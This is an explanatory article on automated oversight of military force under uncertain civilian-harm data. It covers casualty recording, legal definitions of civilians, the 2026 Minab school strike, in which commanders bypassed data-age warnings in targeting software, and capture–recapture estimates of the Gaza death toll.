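# Automated oversight of military force when civilian harm is uncertain, late and disputed

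## Why automated oversight in war depends on disputed facts

Automated oversight of military force is the use of software to monitor or restrain armed forces' use of weapons, based on information about harm to civilians. Civilian harm, narrowly defined, is the death or injury of civilians through military operations. Wider definitions include damage to homes and to services such as water and electricity. Automated oversight relies on two older practices, the law of war and the counting of the dead, and shares the difficulties of both.

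Part of the demand for such software comes from the speed of modern targeting. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, describes a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it cut the time from spotting a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes. In the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces reportedly relied on Anthropic's language model Claude together with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence, proposes targets and helps plan strikes. Officers who check targets at that pace have little time for each one, so a program that checks alongside them has obvious appeal.

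Such a program can be a monitor or a restraint mechanism. A monitor gathers and scores information to report that something has gone wrong. For example, it might compare satellite images of a besieged town and alert an analyst to newly burnt houses. A restraint mechanism is a rule or program that blocks, pauses or limits the use of force when a condition holds. More error is tolerable in a monitor, because an analyst who receives a bad alert can look again before anybody acts on it. By the time anyone can review a restraint mechanism's error, it has already stopped a lawful strike or let an unlawful one through.

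A kitchen smoke alarm has the same working parts. It measures smoke and sounds when the density reaches a set level, its threshold. If it sounds over burnt toast, that is a false alarm. If it stays silent during a fire, that is a miss. The maker can lower the threshold to catch more fires, but this also causes more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. No setting eliminates both errors as long as burnt toast and new fires give off similar smoke. People can tolerate these errors because they can walk into the kitchen and see what actually happened. That is the ground truth, and anyone can judge the alarm against it. In war, the place where harm was reported is often out of reach, and the people who control access may have reasons to misdescribe what happened there.

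### Before a strike and after it

In *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a 2025 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bárbara Morais Figueiredo and Larry Lewis sort the facts that a military needs by when it needs them. Before and during an attack, it needs to know who the civilians are and where they are, the state of the buildings and services they depend on, and the reach of the weapons available. After an attack, it needs an accurate and timely account of the harm, including indirect effects such as a hospital losing its water supply. It also needs to know the types and locations of the munitions used, since some will not have exploded.

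Information about who is at a target quickly goes out of date. A house that was empty on Monday may shelter three families on Tuesday. Facts about the harm a strike caused do not change in this way, but they become known only after the strike, so they can inform only decisions about later ones. A restraint mechanism meant to prevent a particular attack therefore has to rely on estimates of who is there, however accurate the later count of the dead may be.

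Militaries study the likely effects of an operation on the enemy and on their own troops, but Morais Figueiredo and Lewis warn that civilians who are present can go undetected. They add that a better picture of civilian life beforehand also helps a military detect harm afterwards. Planners who never knew a family was in a building have no particular reason to search for them in the rubble. A US programme launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of civilian presence before attacks, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

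### From one death to a published total

Most of what outsiders know about harm after a strike comes from casualty recording, the documentation of deaths one by one, with name, place, date and cause where possible. Casualty estimation instead infers a total that includes unrecorded deaths, using statistical methods such as capture–recapture, which calculates the total from the overlap between incomplete lists. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has recorded casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq, Ukraine, Yemen and elsewhere, and its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019) is detailed enough for a reader to follow a single death through the recording process.

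Suppose a shell hits a house at the edge of a town and kills a woman inside. Her death can be recorded only if someone saw it or finds her body. OHCHR separates primary sources, such as survivors, eyewitnesses and the attackers, from secondary ones, such as relatives, lawyers and reporters who heard the story from others. If the shell killed everyone in the house and the neighbours had already fled, the only people with first-hand knowledge are the gun crew, who may not know what they hit.

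A witness then has to tell someone. Where armed groups monitor phones or punish people for talking, many people will keep quiet, and recorders may get almost no information from one community and far too much from another. Even when a witness does talk, recorders need consent for each use of the account, and they may withhold the account despite consent if sharing it would put the witness in danger.

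To be counted, a casualty report must state at least where and when the incident happened, what kind of incident it was, how many people died and of what, whether they were civilians, and who the alleged perpetrator was. The deaths must also fall within the scope of the count. In armed conflicts, OHCHR has generally counted only deaths and injuries caused directly by weapons, so someone who dies a month later because shelling closed the dialysis clinic is not included.

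Names are the most awkward requirement. In Syria, OHCHR counted a killing only if it had the date, the location, and the victim's first name, family name and father's name. The father's name distinguished people who shared the other two names. This method guards against counting one person twice, but it also excludes victims nobody can identify. OHCHR cautions that leaving them out can skew the data, for instance where they are mostly women and children, and generally advises recording them anyway.

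OHCHR then verifies the information, normally by looking for two more independent and reliable sources that agree with it. If the original source is primary and reliable, one more may be enough. Independence is harder to establish than agreement. Five newspapers that carry the same agency story count as one source, a problem known as circular reporting. The standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below what a criminal court requires, but the woman's death may still not meet it because only her brother will talk.

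The casualty reports that remain go into a published total, with caveats that readers tend to leave out. The UN mission in Libya wrote in January 2019 that its figures were unlikely to be complete and might change as information emerged. Reliable information on Syria became so hard to get that OHCHR at one point stopped trying to produce casualty figures for the country.

Losses multiply across the five steps by which a death comes to be counted: from event to witness, to report, to record, to verification, to total. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four in five deaths get through each step. The share that reaches the total, known as the reporting rate, is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. In a town with working phones and an open hospital, perhaps nine in ten get through each step, which gives a reporting rate of 59 per cent. In a besieged town it might be six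 in ten, which gives 8 per cent. If the same number of people died in both towns, the connected town would look more than seven times as deadly, and a monitor that ranked towns by published deaths would wrongly send its analysts there.

### Uncertainty, delay and dispute

A blank in a casualty database can mean several things. Sometimes it means that nobody knows the missing fact. It may be impossible to identify every victim of a suicide bombing in a crowded street, and where several armed groups operate in one area, investigators may never learn which of them fired. The honest way to record this uncertainty is as a range or as "unknown".

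Some deaths in war are recorded only months later, when a forensic team opens a mass grave or a family finds a match on a list of missing persons. A death from last spring may then appear in this winter's figures. The time between an event and its first appearance in a record is called the reporting delay. Because of it, the most recent days look less violent in the records than they were, and an automated system that reads records as they come in can wrongly classify missing reports as restraint.

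Sometimes people know the facts, or could find them out, but have reasons to say otherwise. An attacker gains by denying deaths. The side under attack may gain by exaggerating the number of deaths, or by listing its dead fighters as civilians. The death toll of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed in this way. So is Britain's account of its part in the war against Islamic State. British forces supported the American campaign in densely populated cities such as Mosul and Raqqa, yet the government still says it has evidence of having killed only one civilian in a decade. CIPS's *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth* gives this example. It is a post on a Canadian research centre's blog by a member of Airwars, a group that collects online evidence of civilian deaths strike by strike. The British wording is careful because it refers only to evidence the government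 has, and a state will have very little evidence if it does not look for any.

British ministers have since explained their lack of assessments for Gaza by pointing to an "opaque and contested information environment". Airwars answers that it has identified more than 15,000 incidents of civilian harm since October 2023. It had published just over 1,000 of them on its website when the article appeared. Airwars campaigns for states to do more of this work, so it is not a disinterested party, but its incident files make it hard to argue that the facts were simply unavailable.

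More data reduces uncertainty and waiting solves the problem of delay, but neither does much to resolve disputes. Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* sets out a few methods recorders use when sources disagree about whether the dead were civilians or fighters: publish the lowest and highest figures, follow the majority of sources, rank some kinds of source above others, or discuss the case as a team. A team can notice that four of its five sources belong to the same ministry, but a program that follows the majority or averages the figures will give more influence to whoever issues the most statements.

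### Who is a civilian

The main written rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but its core rules on attacks also bind states as customary law. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which allows the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 sets out the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian loss "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.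 This last duty is the closest the treaty comes to a restraint mechanism, because it specifies conditions under which an attack must stop.

Whether a precaution is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including the time available. Human Rights Watch, which wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, argues that a force that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

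All of these rules can be applied only if someone can tell civilians from everyone else. The Protocol defines civilians as people who are not members of the armed forces or of certain associated groups, and they keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent years consulting legal experts, who did not all agree. Its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. The link between the act and the harm must be direct. The act must also be specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.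 Under the guidance, someone whose continuous role in an organised armed group is to fight is not a civilian while that role lasts. The ICRC states that the guidance is its own reading of the law and is not binding.

A common example in this debate is a man who farms by day and fights by night. On the ICRC's reading, the law protects him while he farms if he fights only occasionally, but his enemies may attack him there if fighting is his continuous function. Drone footage of him farming would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about his role. Parties dispute this kind of evidence most, and it may be lost if he is killed.

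Article 50 of the Protocol treats a person of doubtful status as a civilian, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as schools and houses. The presumption for buildings can be overcome. Under the two-part test described in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026), the object must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage.

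The US military took a different position until July 2023. Its Law of War Manual had held since 2015 that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, on the rationale that fighters would exploit such a presumption by mixing with civilians. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from West Point, recounts that leading experts called this position a "clear error". The revised manual, as quoted in the posts, requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise. Neither the treaty nor the manual turns "doubt" or "indicates" into a probability, so anyone who writes a restraint mechanism has to choose one.

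Casualty recorders also have defaults for deciding who counts as a civilian. OHCHR gives the example of a system that treats everyone killed in the bombing of a market as a civilian unless there is information to the contrary. A recorder with a stricter default could publish fewer civilian deaths for the same bombing without either recorder having made a mistake.

Even a perfect count of the dead would be the wrong measure for a program meant to detect unlawful attacks. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, and the Department of Defense, in announcing its revised manual, likewise referred to good-faith assessments of the information available at the time. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if it killed forty civilians, or reckless even if it killed nobody.

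### Testing without an answer key

Engineers normally test a machine-learning system on examples that were held back from training and whose answers they already know. For a program that looks for tumours in scans, they use scans with biopsy results and count the false alarms and missed tumours. For civilian harm, the closest equivalent to those results is the casualty record, which is incomplete in the ways already described.

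Grading monitors against such a record can give the worse one a higher score, so a buyer relying on test results would choose it. Suppose twenty of a hundred strikes killed civilians, but the record contains only ten of those twenty. A flawless monitor flags all twenty, and half its warnings are counted as false alarms. A monitor that has only learned which kinds of strike get reported flags the ten recorded cases and gets a perfect score, even though it misses half the strikes that killed civilians.

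Data from a better-documented war may not fill the gaps. Human Rights Watch cautions that data from one conflict may be inappropriate for testing a system meant for another. Buildings, weapons and reporting habits differ between wars. In its view, simulations and field trials give only a partial picture of how a system performs and fails, and an operator looking at a confident output may be unable to tell that the underlying data were incomplete. Human Rights Watch is discussing AI that helps select targets, but a program overseeing the targeting would draw on much the same data.

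Another limit of restraint mechanisms is that, even with better records, nobody can find out whether a blocked strike would have killed civilians, because there is no attack site to visit and no witness to interview. Investigators may eventually discover deaths from strikes the mechanism should have blocked, but they cannot identify the strikes it blocked unnecessarily.

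## The Minab school strike of 2026: warnings bypassed and a toll in dispute

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and reported death tolls still vary. Before the strike, the US military already had a record of how old its intelligence on the building was.

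### A base that became a school

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between school and base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

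The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the morning of the strike, which fell on a Saturday, an ordinary school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, and staff in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children. One father drove off with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. In the Airwars (2026) case file, an injured teacher put the first hit at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. Nobody could have estimated exactly how many children were inside while families were coming and going, but the planners needed to know only that the building was a school, as it had been for about ten years.

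### Documents and anonymous accounts

The fullest public document is a September report by the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the investigators interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, video and munitions. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact". Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's CNN article *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. On this evidence, the missile hit its intended target, and the mistake was in choosing that target.

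The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

Most of what is known about how the building stayed on the target list comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. One told AP that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the information was not shared widely enough between intelligence and military staffs. According to The New Arab, CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but that its findings never reached the database.

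The software officers use to develop targets also had built-in alerts warning that intelligence on Iranian sites was years old and needed re-checking. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, according to a second CNN article, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Normal practice is to update old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) with fresh imagery, according to a New York Times report that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

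The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian-protection office, told AP it was well known there that the list was out of date. Staff cuts then stopped the office's work on updating it.

The people who built the target list never received the analyst's note or the surveillance tool's findings, and the no-strike list was too out of date to help them much. Commanders received the age warnings but set them aside.

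The best support for the anonymous accounts is that they fit the satellite images, which outsiders have analysed for themselves. Senator Tim Kaine's letter of 24 July to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Kaine, 2026) does not independently confirm them. Kaine asks why nobody heeded the analyst's warning, which he dates to 2019, but his source for it is "public reporting". The many articles that repeat CNN or Bloomberg add no new witnesses either.

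### What the Maven Smart System did

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, with Maven's help, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a more modest role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

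Accounts of the school strike also differ in emphasis. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also reports the belief of Petraeus, a retired general, that a human made the final decision. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people.

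These accounts could all be true, since Maven may have recommended a site that was already in the database under the wrong label, and an officer may then have approved it. It is unclear whether the age warning appeared beside the recommendation and how long the approving officer spent on it. According to Semafor, it is also unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images, which could have exposed the error.

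### Who knew what, and when

- **28 February:** US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Their account reached the public only in September, and Iranian state media repeated it in Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). AP's official was more guarded, saying that the military knew it had struck nearby but needed time to verify that a school had been hit.
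- **Early March:** President Trump blamed Iran. Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, traces the claim to an early CIA assessment that was dismissed almost immediately. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's battle damage assessment pointed to the United States, according to Cohen.
- **11 March:** Officials leaked the preliminary finding of US fault to several news organisations. The military had opened a formal investigation and expected it to take months, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).
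- **April:** A general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, submitted findings to it.
- **19 May:** Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports.
- **July:** CNN reported the bypassed warnings. One of its sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Trump said he did not think there could be "a conclusive report", and suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.
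- **September:** The UN mission published its report on the 17th, and Bloomberg published its own investigation the same month.
- **15 October:** Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the inquiry would stay unpublished until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. It had been all but finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). No news of a release had followed by early December.

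Very little of this delay came from difficulty in finding out what happened. AP notes that the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. In the Minab case, commanders never ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said Central Command had blocked anyone from looking into the strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Either way, a monitor that relied on official statements would have listed the strike as "under investigation" for nine months.

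### Counting the dead

Most of the published tolls come from Iranian authorities. Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), a human rights group's bulletin, recorded the official figures from the first two days. Amnesty International (2026) reported the judiciary's first breakdown, and Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated a higher figure that the authorities had given the New York Times. Airwars made its own count from names.

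| Date (2026) | Origin of the figure | Deaths | Who is included | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | State media and officials | 5, rising to 108 | Students, in the evening figure | Hengaw |
| 1 March | Minab's prosecutor | 148, then 165 | Students | Hengaw |
| 3 March | Judiciary news agency | 140 or 150, depending on the addition | Children, 26 teachers, four parents | Amnesty International |
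| By 12 March | Iranian authorities | At least 175 | Everyone | Human Rights Watch |
| 9 April | Minab's prosecutor | 156 | Everyone, including a foetus | Airwars |
| 19 May | Press figure | About 180 | Everyone | Bloomberg Government |
| Early July | Airwars' count | 157 to 168 | Everyone; 157 identified by name | AP |
| July | Iranian state media | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| 17 September | UN fact-finding mission | At least 156 | Everyone | YAC News |

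The death toll rose at first as rescuers dug. Doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and warned that this was probably an undercount. State media settled on a toll of 168, which later fell to 156. The drop is probably related to the condition of the remains. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. A count based on remains can include the same child twice if body parts are counted separately. The 156 include Makan Nasiri, a seven-year-old, although no test has identified his body.

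Some of the confusion is about who was being counted. The prosecutor said 165 "students" had died, which would be nearly the whole school by his own enrolment figure of 170, though an education ministry spokesman put enrolment at 264. The judiciary's breakdown of 3 March gave at least 110 children dead but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. The prosecutor's final count also has 120 children, now 73 boys and 47 girls, so the authorities may have had the number of children nearly right within days. The figure of 182 looks like a mistake in retelling, in which 168, the toll for everybody, was taken as the number of children and adults were then added to it.

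The smallest differences come from definitions and rules of evidence. Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* lists the same children, teachers, parents, driver and pharmacy worker as the prosecutor but omits the foetus. Airwars accepts an official's list only after independent sources support the names on it. Under that rule, it first put the minimum at 152 and later raised it to 157, including 123 children. Press accounts of the UN toll also differ by one. AP reports 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in another town, which leaves 156 for Minab, but EconoTimes reports 157.

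Iran had a propaganda reason to prefer the higher number. Its negotiators called their team "Minab 168", and its footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing pins marked "#168" about two months after Iran's own prosecutor had lowered the toll to 156. Because this revision contradicted a national slogan, it is more believable than an increase would have been. The number of names on Airwars' list is also within one of 156.

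How much the disputed toll matters to an automated system depends on the system's threshold. A restraint mechanism set to act at 50 civilian deaths would have reached its threshold on the first day under every later version of the toll. One set at 160 would have acted on 1 March, but the toll reported in April would no longer have justified that action. Either mechanism would also have needed to know who fired in order to act against the right country. A week after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) found that neither the United States nor Israel had claimed responsibility.

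### A check that needs no casualty figure

A data-age check compares today's date with the date of the newest evidence behind a target's label. It can run before a strike, without witnesses or the other side's agreement. A rule that suspends AI targeting only after evidence of grave civilian harm emerges, such as the one the Minab strike prompted, has none of these advantages.

The exact age limit would hardly have mattered at Minab. The fence was up by 2016, so an entry that still showed a single military compound rested on evidence about ten years old. A limit of either one year or five would have caught it.

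The date the check counts from matters more. Kaine's letter describes the school as having "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. If that is right, officials may have renewed the entry without looking at a recent image, and a check that counted from the last approval would have treated the entry as current. The check has to count from the date of the last image that somebody examined.

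The age of a target's entry does not show whether the building is a school or a barracks, and most old entries are probably still correct, so most age warnings would lead to a re-check that changes nothing. Those re-checks would take analysts' time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 first-day targets carry a warning and each takes two hours to re-check. Forty analysts working ten-hour days would finish in two days. A commander unwilling to wait could attack the other 600 first. Waiting makes little sense for a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone by the evening, but a building beside a naval base will still be there.

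According to CNN, the software gave a correct warning at Minab, but the strike went ahead because bypassing the warning was quicker than acting on it. An override could require a named officer to write down a reason and an officer from another command to agree. Commanders could still override a warning in an emergency, but overriding would not save time if it took longer than checking a new satellite image.

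Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Better verification would help with outdated entries that no tool or analyst has noticed, but it would not have helped with warnings that commanders had already decided to ignore.

### Was it a human failure?

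Semafor's sources have a good case, because people lost track of the analyst's finding and bypassed alerts that the software had correctly raised. The wrong label was already years old by the time of the war, and officers working from paper files could have attacked the same building.

But software changed how those people worked by letting staff propose far more targets in a day, with no matching increase in the number that analysts could re-check. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Human approval added less protection than it seems to. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, and an officer who relies on the same wrong label as the software does not provide an independent check. If a surveillance tool's findings never reach the targeting database,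 that is also a fault in the automated system, regardless of who failed to connect them.

The objection is right that commanders are responsible, since they made the decision and nothing published so far indicates that Maven mislabelled the building. But that does not clear the system, because the rules for overriding a warning are part of a restraint mechanism, and someone chose to make overriding easy. Maven's share of the blame depends largely on how the school got onto the first day's target list. Kaine's letter refers to "preselected lists of targets". If officers had put the school on such a list by hand, Maven mainly added speed. If Maven picked it out of a large database of old entries, the software also helped to choose a school as a target. The unpublished inquiry is the most likely place to find the answer.

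## The death toll in Gaza: lists, overlaps and household surveys

Published death tolls for Gaza differ by tens of thousands, compared with a few dozen for the Minab school. The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when a Hamas-led attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel. A ceasefire took effect in October 2025, though Gaza's hospitals still report new deaths from attacks. The official toll stood at 74,812 on 5 December 2026, according to the Palestinian news agency WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026). Researchers have checked earlier official figures by comparing incomplete lists of names and by interviewing households. Both methods suggest that those figures missed between a third and two-fifths of violent deaths.

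### How a name reaches the official list

Gaza's Ministry of Health, which Hamas runs, compiles the official toll. In the first months of the war, it counted a death when the body reached a hospital. BBC's *Gaza health ministry denies manipulating death toll figures* describes a man registering the deaths of his cousin's wife and two small children at al-Shifa Hospital. Staff asked him for their full names and ID numbers. The ID numbers, which come from a population registry that Israel administers, make the list unusually easy to check. As of April 2025, Israel had not officially challenged any name on it.

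Medics entered each death in a computer network run from al-Shifa hospital. In earlier wars, its totals had closely matched later UN and Israeli military counts, according to ReliefWeb's *Inside Gaza's graveyard*. Gaza's health ministry began publishing lists of the dead on 23 October 2023, according to *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict*.

The network collapsed in November 2023, when Israeli raids on hospitals in Gaza City destroyed data centres and cut the connection to the civil registry. Of the four officials who ran the al-Shifa data centre, one died in an air strike and three went missing when Israeli forces seized the building, according to a Palestinian health official cited in another ReliefWeb article. Hospitals in the south then had to type in every name and ID number. In the north, staff used pen and paper, and when casualties overwhelmed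 them, hospital spokespeople only counted the bodies. In March 2024, 81 per cent of the deaths added to the toll had no name attached.

As a result, the headline total combined a list of people with a headcount. At the end of June 2024 the total was 37,877, but the list published for that date had 28,185 entries.

Early in 2024 the ministry introduced an online form on which relatives could report a death even if nobody had recovered the body. If the form showed that the body had passed through a hospital, officials added the name and subtracted one from the count of unidentified dead, which avoided counting the person twice. Hospitals in the north also regained their computers. The number of unidentified dead fell from 15,070 in March to 7,200 in early August.

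The list still omits thousands of bodies under the rubble and people who died of hunger, cold or untreated illness. It does not separate civilians from fighters.

### Names taken off the list

The online form also introduced errors. Relatives had reported some people who died of natural causes and others who were alive in Israeli prisons. A judicial committee now reviews each case. The ministry removed 1,852 names between October 2024 and April 2025, 97 per cent of which had come through the form, according to van der Merwe's *Hundreds of names removed from official Gaza war death list* (Sky News, 2025). *Hamas-run health ministry quietly removes thousands from Gaza death toll, researchers find* (Euronews, 2025) gives a higher figure of 3,400 removals, including at least 1,000 children. The two counts probably compare different editions of the list.

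HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, called the removals a sign of "deliberate manipulation, not honest error". The ministry's head of statistics, Zaher al-Wahidi, told the BBC that they were a precaution and that some names might return. Michael Spagat, an economist who chairs the monitoring group Every Casualty Counts, pointed out that the latest changes had slightly raised the share of adult men, which he saw as evidence against a plan to exaggerate deaths of women and children. But a ministry that had padded the list with women and children and later withdrew them would have produced the same shift. The number of removals is better evidence against such a plan. Even 3,400 names would be less than 7 per cent of a list that then had 50,609 entries, and critics could find the removals only because the ministry publishes the names.

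Each record in the list once had a code showing whether the name came from the ministry, the public form or a committee. Tech for Palestine, which republishes the list as data, dropped the code after the ministry stopped using it. This made the list harder to use, because a program could have relied on the code to set aside unreviewed entries from the form.

### Estimating the dead from overlapping lists

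Reviewing entries can remove false names, but finding out how many names are missing requires a second source. Airwars collected the names of people whom public sources had reported dead in the first three weeks of the war, and found 75 per cent of them on the ministry's list. A later study covering nine months found that only 54 per cent of the people in online obituaries (1,721 of 3,190) were in the ministry's records. One would expect this drop after the hospital network collapsed.

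Capture–recapture estimates the total from such a comparison. Biologists developed it to count fish and birds by marking the animals in a first catch, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second. To count the dead, statisticians use lists of names instead of catches.

Suppose a hospital lists 600 dead and a charity, working separately, lists 400. Matching the names shows that 240 people are on both lists, so the hospital had found 60 per cent of the charity's dead. If it also found 60 per cent of everyone who died, then its 600 names are 60 per cent of the total:

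total = 600 × 400 / 240 = 1,000

Together the lists hold 600 + 400 − 240 = 760 different people, which leaves 240 on neither. (That this equals the overlap is a coincidence of the numbers.)

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose instead that the charity gets some of its names from hospital staff. The overlap might then be 300, and the formula would give 600 × 400 / 300 = 800 deaths, although 1,000 people still died. Together the lists would name 700 people, so 300 deaths would be missing from both, but the estimate would imply only 100.

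Dependence can also raise the estimate. If families turn to the charity mainly when no body has reached a hospital, the overlap might be only 200, and the estimate would be 1,200.

The method also requires that all deaths fall within the period the lists cover, that everyone has the same chance of being listed, and that names are matched correctly. If spelling differences hid 24 of the 240 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,111. People with no surviving relatives are likely to be missing from every list, which lowers the estimate.

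### Three lists from Gaza

In January 2025 Jamaluddine and colleagues published a capture–recapture study in *The Lancet* that covered the war up to 30 June 2024. They used the ministry's hospital list, its online form and obituaries from social media. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, reanalysed the same data and set out the overlaps:

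| Where the name appears | People |
|---|---|
| Hospital list only | 19,048 |
| Online form only | 5,104 |
| Obituaries only | 1,469 |
| Hospital list and form | 1,929 |
| Hospital list and obituaries | 1,173 |
| Form and obituaries | 351 |
| All three | 197 |
| **Total named** | **29,271** |

Applying the two-list formula to each pair of lists shows how much dependence between lists affects the estimate. The hospital list and the form give about 79,700 deaths, the hospital list and the obituaries about 52,000, and the form and the obituaries about 44,100. The first figure is probably too high, because families often used the form when there was no body for a hospital to register. The last is probably too low, because relatives who fill in a form are also likely to post an obituary.

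A third list, of 3,190 people with obituaries, makes it possible to correct for some of this. Of these people, 197 were on both the hospital list and the form, 1,173 only on the hospital list, 351 only on the form, and 1,469 on neither. If the hospital list and the form were independent within this group, 197 × 1,469 would equal 1,173 × 351. The first product is only about 0.70 times the second, so people in this group who were on one of the two lists were less likely to be on the other.

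The next step is to assume that the same ratio holds among people without obituaries, an assumption statisticians call "no highest-order interaction". The number missing from all three lists is then about 0.70 × 19,048 × 5,104 / 1,929, or roughly 35,400. Adding the 29,271 named people gives about 64,700 dead. The data cannot be used to test this assumption, because that would require knowing how many people were on no list.

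Jamaluddine and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method. They filled in missing ages, sexes and dates of death statistically, fitted several models with different kinds of dependence and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury, with a 95 per cent interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The official total of 37,877 was 41 per cent lower. Some coverage reversed this comparison, including Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study* (2025), which describes the estimate as about 41 per cent higher than the official count, when it was 70 per cent higher.

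Dulce Rubio and colleagues objected to the averaging because at most one of the competing assumptions about dependence can be right. They also handled missing data differently. Two-thirds of the people found only in obituaries had no recorded age or month of death. The reanalysis gave more weight to similar people with complete records, instead of filling in the gaps first, and then applied a correction for errors in the models. Its estimate was 59,441 deaths, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173.

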